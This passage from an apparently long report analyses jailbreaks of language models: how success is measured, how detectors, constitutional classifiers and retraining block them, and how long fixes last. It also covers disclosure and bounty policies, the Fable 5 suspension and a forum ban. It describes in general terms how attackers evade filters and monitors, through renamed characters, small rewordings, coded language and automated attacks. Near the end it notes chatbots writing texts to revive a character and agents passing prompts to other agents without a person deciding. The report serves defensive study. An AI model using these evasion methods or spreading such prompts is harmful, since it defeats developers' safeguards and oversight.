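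Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, using the software's default level of randomness. With one answer per request, the stricter judge found no successes. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while one of the researchers, after a rough reading, put the figure at 42%. Researchers who give a jailbreak more attempts than the plain requests can credit it with successes that come from repetition alone.

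## How safety fixes work and how long they last

A developer that learns of a working jailbreak can block its wording, update a separate detector to recognise similar prompts, or retrain the model to refuse them. The table compares these fixes. Its times are approximate because they depend on the company and how much it tests a change before release.

| Fix | What it stops | Time needed | Cost to harmless users |
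|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known wording | Copies and close rewordings | Often less than a day | Refusals of harmless prompts that contain the blocked wording |
| Updating a detector | Similar prompts, including some new variants | About a day to a few weeks | False alarms, which the developer can trade against missed attacks |
| Retraining the model | Potentially any prompt that uses the method | A week to many months | More refusals, and unrelated changes in the model's answers |

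One safety fix is to block specific wording. A filter could reject any prompt that asks a chatbot to play a character called DAN, but users could get past it by renaming the character. A filter that rejected every request to play a character would catch the renamed version, but it would also block a teacher who wants the chatbot to answer pupils' questions as Napoleon.

### ChatGPT's November 2023 update

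OpenAI seems to have made a fairly narrow fix in late 2023 that mainly affected jailbreaks. Of the 55 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested on successive versions of GPT-3.5, 39 (70.9%) had a success rate below 0.1 on the November version. The success rate for forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak barely changed, from 0.410 in March to 0.416 in November, so the model hadn't become more likely to refuse them.

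Small changes to the wording undid much of the fix.

| Share of words changed | Average success rate | Success rate of the most effective prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.477 |
| 1% | 0.269 | 0.517 |
| 5% | 0.388 | 0.778 |
| 10% | 0.279 | 0.857 |

One per cent of a typical jailbreak is only a few words. The average success rate was lower when 10% of the words were changed than when 5% were, perhaps because heavier changes made some prompts harder for the model to follow. Shen and colleagues usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original success rate, so part of the gain may come from having several tries.

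The fix also missed some jailbreaks that nobody had reworded. Among 129 prompts from small families, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November version. OpenAI may not have seen these prompts, or not often enough to act.

### Training on a few examples

A detector can cover more than a list of phrases can because it learns from examples, but a new jailbreak supplies very few of them. To get more, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, gave a language model a successful example of a jailbreak method and had it write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They then trained a detector on the imitations and a set of harmless prompts, and tested it on new attacks.

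The researchers did this for six jailbreak methods and three models. With one example of each method, the detector reduced attack success by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind and by 93.6% on variants it hadn't seen. These reductions are relative, so an attack that used to succeed half the time would now succeed 0.2% of the time with new prompts of the same kind and 3.2% of the time with unseen variants.

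When Peng and colleagues trained the detector only on the original examples, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 imitations per method, the rate fell to about 1.3%.

They also tried blocking prompts by their wording. A language model wrote search patterns to match the known jailbreaks, then adjusted them to avoid catching harmless prompts. With one example of each jailbreak method, the patterns reduced the success of similar attacks more than fifteenfold. They are therefore a reasonable first response, but they did much worse than the retrained detector on unseen variants.

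The retrained detector refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the harmless prompts used for training and testing all came from the WildChat log. Peng and colleagues accept that this probably explains part of the result.

A larger limitation is that the researchers chose the unseen variants in advance. A real attacker would see which prompts the detector blocked and adapt the next one. The developer also has to notice a jailbreak before it can respond. Peng and colleagues therefore think rapid response suits cases where each harmful answer does little damage, or where an attacker needs many answers over a long period. A fix made after the first successful jailbreak would come too late if a single answer could cause a disaster.

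In tests, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a detector that updates itself after release, needed only two rounds of updates to learn fixed jailbreak templates such as the AIM character, but needed more for more complicated attacks. The updates didn't make it noticeably worse on familiar prompts.

The security company Sangfor has since used a similar approach on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates a small detector the company sells. Staff first confirm a new threat and collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and other software checks them and retrains the detector.

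The harmless half of the training examples is meant to keep the detector from blocking harmless requests. If every example in an unusual style were harmful, the detector would learn to block the style itself. So for a new jailbreak technique, the system also rewrites ordinary requests in the same style and labels them harmless. For a new harmful subject, such as help with illegal gambling, it adds legitimate questions on that subject.

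Each update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff dealt with a new threat by hand. In the two months after April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. These are the company's own results, since some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and they measure how quickly it released fixes rather than how long the fixes lasted. The times also seem to start once staff have confirmed a threat, so they would exclude any earlier period in which attackers used it unnoticed.

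### How a detector goes out of date

A detector can become less accurate even if nobody reports a new jailbreak, because the prompts people send change over time. Piet and colleagues measured this with their 2023 benchmark, which they built partly from the JailbreakChat voting data. They trained a detector on the first month of prompts and left it unchanged. Its false negative rate, the share of jailbreaks it missed, rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

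The researchers then tried self-training, in which a detector learns from its own labels:

1. People label the first month's prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and the researchers train a detector on them.
2. The detector labels all the prompts that arrive the following week.
3. The researchers add those prompts to the training data, treat the detector's labels as correct, and retrain it.
4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and the process repeats.

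Over the whole period, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks and the self-trained one missed 0.3%, with both set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts. Self-training did as well as weekly retraining on human labels, which would be far too expensive for a large service.

A detector can learn from its own guesses, but only if jailbreaks change a little at a time. Suppose it recognises a jailbreak by its opening, its character's name and its list of rules. If someone changes only the name, the detector still flags the prompt because the rest is familiar. Once retrained on that label, it also associates the new name with jailbreaks, so it may recognise a later version that keeps the name but changes the opening. If someone changes everything at once, the detector will probably label the prompt harmless, and the next round of training will reinforce that mistake.

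Piet and colleagues found several ways to make self-training fail. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even at a more lenient false positive rate of 0.3%. Retraining it monthly rather than weekly raised this to 4.4%. With human labels throughout, the figure stayed at 0.2% in both cases. Starting with enough human labels seems to matter more than retraining often, because a detector that began with a full month of labels did equally well in the final month of the data whether they retrained it weekly or monthly.

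To save computing, the researchers also tried retraining only on the half of the prompts about which the detector was least certain. At a 1% false positive rate, the retrained detector missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector they never retrained. A detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so leaving out the easy ones probably raises the share of wrong labels in the training data.

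The self-trained detector failed most seriously on attacks unlike anything in the training data. Piet and colleagues produced jailbreaks with two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and the detector caught only 14% of the successful GCG prompts and 10% of the successful AutoDAN prompts.

All these results depend on attackers not knowing about the detector or not writing prompts to avoid it. The people who wrote the 2023 jailbreaks were trying to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and the detector didn't exist yet. If they could have tested prompts against it, they would presumably have looked for changes large enough to fool it. The 0.3% is therefore weak evidence about determined attackers, though it is good evidence about gradual drift.

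A developer could also watch for signs that a detector needs attention. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes comparing the internal representations of incoming attacks with those of known kinds. If they differed enough, the developer would investigate or recalibrate, while the ordinary detector kept screening individual prompts.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues' other method, active monitoring, identifies jailbreaks by their effects. A filter picks out the model's harmful answers. Software then runs the researchers' test for universal jailbreaks on the prompts that produced those answers. The test tries each exploit with ten other harmful requests on a small model.

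Active monitoring needs no training on past jailbreaks, and its accuracy didn't fall over the ten months of data. It caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, far more than the self-trained detector. It did worse than that detector on the ordinary jailbreaks in the benchmark, catching 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless prompts.

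Either step can fail. The filter misses a jailbreak if the user attached a mild request to it, because the answer looks harmless. The test often failed on the automated attacks, whose nonsensical text is hard to separate from the request. It can also miss very long jailbreaks, which leave the small model little room to answer. Exploits that work on the company's own model but not on the small one may get through as well.

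False alarms also occur because the small model sometimes answers a harmful request without any jailbreak, so an ordinary harmful question can look like a powerful exploit. Others occur because the filter reacts to words such as "wound" in innocent answers.

Active monitoring flags a prompt only after the model has written a harmful answer, so it is more useful for finding new jailbreaks than for blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could add the jailbreaks it finds to the detector's training data. Of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed, 57% had produced a harmful answer, and active monitoring caught three-quarters of those.

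### Missed attacks and false alarms

A small error rate can produce many errors on a busy service. Suppose a chatbot receives one million prompts a week, of which 10,000 are jailbreaks and 990,000 are harmless. These volumes are hypothetical, but the error rates come from Piet and colleagues.

| Detector | Missed jailbreaks per week | False alarms per week |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, when new | 20 | 990 |
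| Unchanged, after nine months | 550 | 990 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 30 | 990 |
| Retrained weekly, with a more lenient false positive rate | 20 | 9,900 |
| Active monitoring | 1,850 | 9,900 |

In the fourth row, the developer lets the detector flag 1% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1%. The detector then catches ten more jailbreaks a week but raises 8,910 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if each missed jailbreak is very dangerous. The last row understates how well active monitoring works, because many of the 1,850 jailbreaks it misses produced no harmful answer.

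False alarms matter more when jailbreaks are rare. If only 1,000 of the million prompts were jailbreaks, the self-trained detector would catch 997 of them but also flag 999 harmless prompts, so about half of its flags would be false alarms.

The false positive rate may be different on a real service. Piet and colleagues' 19,650 harmless prompts all came from one source, and a rate of 0.1% corresponds to only about 20 mistakes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one kind of harmless traffic may produce a different false positive rate on another. If the imaginary chatbot's true rate were 0.5%, it would have 4,950 false alarms a week instead of 990.

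### Constitutional classifiers

The detectors described so far mostly learn what jailbreaks look like. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn which subjects to block. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. It might allow explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid advice on obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes requests and answers for each category, and software translates them, paraphrases them and applies known jailbreak methods. The researchers then use this material to train one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers.

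The answer classifier rechecks the answer after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer changes the list of rules, called the constitution, and generates new training data. A prompt with a new disguise may still fail because the answer has to contain the forbidden information, unless the attacker can disguise the answer too. The drawback is that the classifiers don't cover subjects the constitution leaves out. Anthropic tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

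In the first large test, people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to make a model protected by a classifier answer ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. One report seemed to describe one, but the attack relied on a programming error that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Errors like this can make a fix fail even if its classifier works. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use.

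Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a public test of an improved version. For a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. By then, 339 people had spent about 3,700 hours trying.

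This is one of the few direct measurements of how long a safeguard lasts. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged, although on a real service it could have updated them after suspicious activity. An automatic grader also told participants whether their answers were good enough, feedback that someone seeking real weapons information wouldn't have. Both conditions made the safeguard easier to break. But a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

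*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes several later versions. The main change was judging each answer together with the request that produced it, because some attackers had made the model use coded language that looked harmless on its own. The final version also runs a check on the model's internal representations that takes very little compute, and sends only the suspicious 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Frequent false alarms from this check are acceptable because a flag leads to a closer look rather than an immediate refusal.

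In the table, a serious vulnerability means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
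| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final version, and found one vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call its protection the strongest they measured, but one vulnerability is too few to establish that. If the final version had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the one before it, testers would still find at most one in that many attempts about half the time, assuming the attempts were independent and equally skilled. Paid testers didn't find a universal jailbreak for the earlier version either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

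The 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak also don't show that the final version would last longer than the one that broke in February 2025. If participants in the public test of that earlier version spread their work evenly over the week, they had spent about 2,600 hours without success by the end of the fifth day.

The reduction in computing is clearer, with the final version adding about 3.5% as much computing as the separate classifiers. It refused 0.05% of requests in December 2025, while the system in the first paper increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. However, Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests, so much of the apparent improvement comes from comparing different systems and measurements. A 0.05% rate would mean 500 refusals per million prompts, some of them presumably justified.

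A jailbreak that gets past a classifier may also make the model less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two evasive techniques. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. This large difference suggests that attackers could find a technique that lowers accuracy less.

### Retraining and downloaded weights

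Retraining can stop more adversarial prompts than a filter because it changes how the model responds to every prompt. If a model learns to refuse a harmful request whatever character it is playing, users can't get around the refusal by inventing a new character. But a developer can't be sure that the model has learned this general rule and not just how to recognise the training examples. The developer also has to check that the model still does everything else well.

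A more thorough fix doesn't always last longer. Representation rerouting is a training method that aims to remove a model's ability to produce harmful answers by changing its internal representations. Peng and colleagues describe it as a substantial improvement, but say people publicly broke it within hours of its release. Franco's results for Fable 5.1 suggest that a later model version can also lose some of an earlier version's protection.

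How many people receive a fix depends on who runs the model. When a company runs it on its own servers, users only send and receive text, so the company can replace the model or add a detector, and every user's next prompt goes through the new system. The company can also withdraw an old version, as OpenAI did with the models behind three of the criminal chatbots that Lin and colleagues studied.

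A developer can't change or delete model weights that someone has downloaded, because the files are on that person's computer and can run without any connection to the developer. The developer can remove the original download page, but people may have already shared copies. It can also publish a safer version or a detector to run alongside the model, but whoever has the old files decides whether to use either, and someone who wants to use an old jailbreak has good reason to keep the old version.

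New fixes for open models can still be useful to businesses that offer those models to customers. Such a business can install the new version and update its own detector, much as OpenAI or Anthropic can. Its customers then get the fix, but the original model files remain as vulnerable as before.

### Calculating a fix's lifespan

A fix's lifespan can be defined as the time from its release until someone first finds a variant of the blocked prompt that works reliably on the protected system. This definition requires a standard for "reliably" and a rule for what counts as a variant. Anthropic required a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to all eight questions, and by that standard the classifiers in its demo lasted five to seven days. If one detailed answer to one question had been enough, they would have lasted much less time.

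A simple calculation shows how quickly small risks add up. Suppose people write 100 new variants every week and each has a 0.1% chance of getting past the fix. These figures are invented. If the variants are independent, the chance that the fix survives *n* weeks is

> 0.999^(100 × *n*)

If a fix stops 99.9% of the variants of an adversarial prompt and people try about 100 independent variants a week, the chance that none has got through is about 90% after one week, 50% after seven weeks and 0.5% after a year. If each variant had a 0.3% chance of getting through instead of 0.1%, the fix would have even odds of lasting a little over two weeks.

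The self-trained detector also misses 0.3% of prompts, but Piet and colleagues' result doesn't imply a lifespan of two weeks. The calculation is based on new variants, whereas their rate is per prompt, and many of the prompts repeat the same exploit with a different payload. A variant that gets past a detector also has to work on the model behind it.

The independence assumption is doubtful too. People copy from one another, so many variants will succeed or fail together. Suppose the 100 weekly variants are ten groups of ten near-copies, and every prompt in a group has the same result. That leaves only ten independent tests a week, so the fix has even odds of lasting about 69 weeks instead of seven.

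The assumption that a detector misses each prompt independently can fail badly for automated attacks. Piet and colleagues made 1,600 AutoDAN prompts by combining 32 exploits with 50 payloads. If each prompt had independently had a 0.3% chance of getting past the self-trained detector, it would have missed about five of them, but it missed about 1,450. When a method is unfamiliar to a detector, nearly every prompt that uses it may get through, so how soon someone introduces a new method may matter more than the number of small variations.

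Attackers also learn from failures, which makes later variants more likely to succeed. Suppose each variant's chance of success starts at 0.1% and doubles every week. The fix then has about a 50% chance of lasting three weeks. Nobody has measured how fast the chance rises, and it probably depends on how much attackers can learn from each refusal. The grader in Anthropic's demo gave participants unusually good feedback.

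A developer can also replace a fix after it fails, so repair time matters as much as the fix's lifespan. In the original example, a fix lasts ten weeks on average, which is longer than the even-odds figure because a few fixes last a very long time. If the developer notices each failure at once and updates a detector within a day, a working variant is available about 1.4% of the time. If the developer has to wait 13 weeks for a retrained model, one is available about 57% of the time.

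## Publishing, reporting or withholding a working prompt

Someone who discovers a working jailbreak can decide who else gets it first. If they post it online, strangers and the developer see it at the same time, so people can copy it while the developer is still working on a fix. If they report it privately, the developer can start on a fix before the prompt is public, but might not.

| Choice | Who gets the prompt | When a fix can begin | Main weakness |
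|---|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Anyone | When the developer notices the post | People can use the prompt before the fix |
| Private report to one developer | That developer | When the right team reads the report | The developer may ignore it, and others don't hear of it |
| Paid bounty | The developer that runs the bounty | When the finder submits the prompt | The terms may stop the finder from warning others |
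| Shared report | Several developers | At about the same time for all of them | Some may be slow, and more people could leak the prompt |
| Secrecy | The finder and perhaps a few friends | When the developer finds the prompt itself | Other people may discover it too |

Whether the finder publishes a jailbreak or keeps it confidential can change its severity rating. Anthropic has published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and one of its four scores measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on this measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero.

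### A prompt that worked on many models

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, came across a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while building research tools. He later tested it on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. It succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on the nine most vulnerable models. Only four models, three of them recent Anthropic models, never gave a fully harmful answer. Another language model graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but grading errors are unlikely to explain such high rates.

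In September 2025, Barton-Cooper began reporting an adversarial prompt to developers. Some fixed the problem, while others released new models that were still vulnerable. He published the results in 2026 but withheld the prompt. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes one attempt to report a universal jailbreak. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed screenshots of several extremely harmful answers to the safety address of xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automatic reply.

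Later versions of SpaceXAI's Grok resisted his prompt much better. The company may have acted on a report without telling him, or it may have improved its safeguards for other reasons. A finder who hears nothing from the company can't tell whether publishing is safe.

Withholding the prompt also didn't keep its ideas private. Barton-Cooper believes that other people had already published every technique it used, and another jailbreaker independently posted a prompt with a similar approach soon after he found his. He did withhold a tested template that anyone could have used by inserting a request. That probably matters most for people who couldn't have assembled one themselves.

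### Bounty terms

OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders for some jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its biological safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI later raised the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6, which became the only model in scope after 27 July 2026. Participants need OpenAI's approval, and a non-disclosure agreement covers everything they write, receive or discover.

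Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* runs continuously on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive reports of security flaws. Accepted participants get free access to a test version with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public model. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak.

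A bounty may not cover the cost of finding a jailbreak. The research organisation FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that cost less than an estimated $14,000. Someone who spends that much needs at least a 28% chance of winning $50,000 to break even. Professional testers may already have the necessary tools, but an amateur could spend months on a prompt that gets the model to answer only four of the five questions, and then receive a smaller award only if OpenAI chooses to give one.

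The confidentiality terms cause the most difficulty when a jailbreak works on more than one company's models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Anthropic's rule that participants may not disclose jailbreaks without consent, even after a fix. They argue that neither company's agreement clearly allows a finder to warn other developers. A bounty can therefore help one company fix a jailbreak sooner but delay fixes at other companies.

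Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 has different terms. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open here because of outside pressure over Fable 5. Another possible reason is that instructions for a chemical weapon remain dangerous after a developer fixes the jailbreak, whereas a software flaw becomes less useful to attackers once it is repaired. That difference would justify keeping the answers secret, but not banning people from telling another developer that its model is vulnerable.

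The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI have supported bounties for safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Most large developers don't offer such bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google instead directs people to feedback buttons in its products. These buttons provide no place to describe the method and no sign that anyone has read the report.

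Google's reason is that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments support this, at least for attackers who don't adapt to the new detector. Even if Google is right that the underlying weakness takes years to fix, that is no reason to refuse examples that would help with a partial fix today.

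### One report for several developers

Someone who finds a working prompt and wants to warn every affected company has to do most of the work alone. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic asks people to send a separate report to each organisation. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in the forms to notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the systems collect different information and have incompatible rules about sharing it.

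FLARE-AI, which Zhu and colleagues released in July 2026, produces one report for many recipients. The person reporting a flaw answers six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and the software suggests which developers, security bodies and databases should receive the report. At release, the system was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its design follows an earlier proposal, by 34 authors, for shared reporting systems and protections for researchers who test models in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises that proposal.

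Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would check each reported jailbreak and rate its severity. It would notify every affected developer at once and keep the prompt confidential for a limited time while they worked on fixes. The finder could then publish the prompt. Their proposal is based on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model took to fix.

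Fixing a software bug usually stops the published attack from working on updated copies. A blocked jailbreak, however, may work again after rewording, so publishing its full text after the fix could still help attackers. If people have downloaded the model, some copies may always remain vulnerable.

Sharing a prompt with more developers also makes a leak more likely. As a hypothetical example, if each of 12 developers independently had a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 22%. A clearinghouse might therefore first send developers a description of the prompt and some of the harmful answers it produced, and give the full prompt only to those that need it for a fix.

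### Does publishing a prompt reduce harm?

Publishing can force a developer to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even when companies listen, they dispute a jailbreak's severity and set their own timetable for fixing it. A company may also prefer not to acknowledge a report, because a record that it knew of a danger could help someone sue it for negligence. Once the prompt is public, customers can see that it works and ask why the company hasn't stopped it.

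Publishing a prompt also lets other people check whether it works, which matters because developers have reasons to play down a jailbreak and finders have reasons to exaggerate it. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Outsiders need the prompt, or at least the model's full answers, to decide who is right.

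However, someone who finds a working prompt can get some of these benefits without posting it. Barton-Cooper named the models that failed, which puts pressure on their developers, and offered a fuller version to affected companies and government AI safety institutes. An institute could rerun his tests and publish the result. This is less convincing than letting anyone try the prompt, but much safer if the prompt gets models to give detailed help with weapons.

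The argument for withholding a working prompt is that people can copy it in seconds, long before developers can defend against it. Even Sangfor's automated system takes most of a day to update a detector, and retraining a model can take months. Some of the people who copy a prompt may also be dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks.

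A rough calculation with entirely invented figures helps compare public and private disclosure. A user-day is one day during which one person has a working prompt.

| | People with the prompt | Days until the fix | User-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder posts it | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Finder reports it privately | 10 | 60 | 600 |

The ten people in the second row found the prompt independently. Publishing results in fewer user-days than reporting privately only if more than 33 people already have the prompt, or if the developer would take more than 200 days to act on a private report. If the prompt also works on a second company's model, and that company takes 60 days to act even under public pressure, publishing adds 60,000 user-days.

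User-days don't measure harm exactly, because the ten people who found the prompt themselves may be more capable than most of the 1,000 who copied it. If so, a long delay is worse than the table shows. By this calculation, a private report with a deadline is the better choice, especially for a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder can publish the results first and keep the prompt private.

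An unreported secret prompt carries the same risk of independent discovery, but it doesn't get even a slow fix. People who keep one for their own use, as some Discord users tried to do in 2023, may make it last longer, but they also leave the developer unaware of a weakness that others may be using.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a privately reported jailbreak led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, after releasing them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small number of trusted organisations working on cyber defence.

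Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, wherever that person was. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. Willison (2026) queried Fable 5 about once a minute that evening and lost access at 9:59pm.

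Anthropic complained that the letter didn't give details of the security concern. It had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order, and said other public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

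Anthropic gave a fuller account on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which says the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

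Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has designed vulnerability programmes for Microsoft and the US government, read the report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

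Moussouris's account and Anthropic's may describe the same output. A script that tests a patch by trying to trigger the original flaw can also show an attacker how to trigger it on an unpatched computer. Anthropic and Moussouris agree that the result wasn't dangerous, but the public can't check because the report is private. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, and Anthropic had chosen her. She told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company wasn't paying her.

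The government has said little about the technical evidence. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), relaying an Axios report, cites an official who said another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. The official also said Anthropic had refused a request to pause the release. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he wouldn't confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

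Hall instead attributes the order to a viral jailbreak by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. Hall published this explanation on 16 June, before Anthropic mentioned Amazon's report, and gave no evidence that the viral post prompted the order. The official's reference to another company fits Amazon better than Pliny. The viral claim might have added to officials' concern, but the available statements suggest that Amazon's private report was the immediate cause.

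Some security experts doubted that any jailbreak justified the order. Dozens signed an open letter asking the government to lift it, according to CyberScoop, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. The government has refused to publish its assessment, so it is hard to test either explanation.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return for a limited group. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had addressed the risks, but Fortune (2026) notes that his letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

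By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster reports of serious jailbreaks.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. The extra false alarms support the second prediction. The 99% figure counts against the first, although it comes from Anthropic and covers one technique rather than every way of asking for a repair. The practical gain in safety may also be small, because requests the classifier blocks go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities.

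The dispute over severity led Anthropic and its partners to draft their rating scale. On that scale, a jailbreak that adds nothing to what other available tools can do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would get that rating. A common scale could have given the company and the government a clearer way to argue about the report. But because Anthropic helped to write this one afterwards, an independent body should do the scoring.

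### The ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak

Platforms can also make jailbreaks harder to share by closing communities devoted to them. In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users according to PiunikaWeb, a technology news site. Reddit cited its Rule 8, which generally covers interference with the normal use of the site, and users said they had received no warning. New terms at X, effective from 15 January 2026, forbade jailbreaking and prompt injection meant to override safety controls.

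PiunikaWeb reported that former members were filling Discord servers and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It named no servers and gave no numbers, so it's unclear how many people were involved. The site also saw signs of a coordinated effort by the major platforms, but similar decisions at about the same time don't show that the companies planned them together.

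The ban probably affected casual users most. Most accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection posted only one jailbreak, and their owners may not bother to look for a new forum. The few persistent authors have more reason to move. A ban could therefore reduce copying but do little to stop people from inventing new prompts.

While a public forum is open, developers can collect new jailbreaks from it and use them to update their detectors. If a ban moves the same people to invitation-only servers, fewer strangers will copy their prompts, but developers may take longer to learn of them. Comparing the two effects would require dated copies of the same prompts from before and after the ban, including some from the servers they joined.

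## Prompts that models themselves pass on

People chose to copy the jailbreaks described so far, but a language model can also write copies and sometimes send them. Some chatbots have written texts meant to bring back a particular character, and their users then posted those texts online. Software agents, which are language models connected to tools such as email and file editing, can write a text and send it to other agents without a person deciding to pass it on.

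### Seeds and spores

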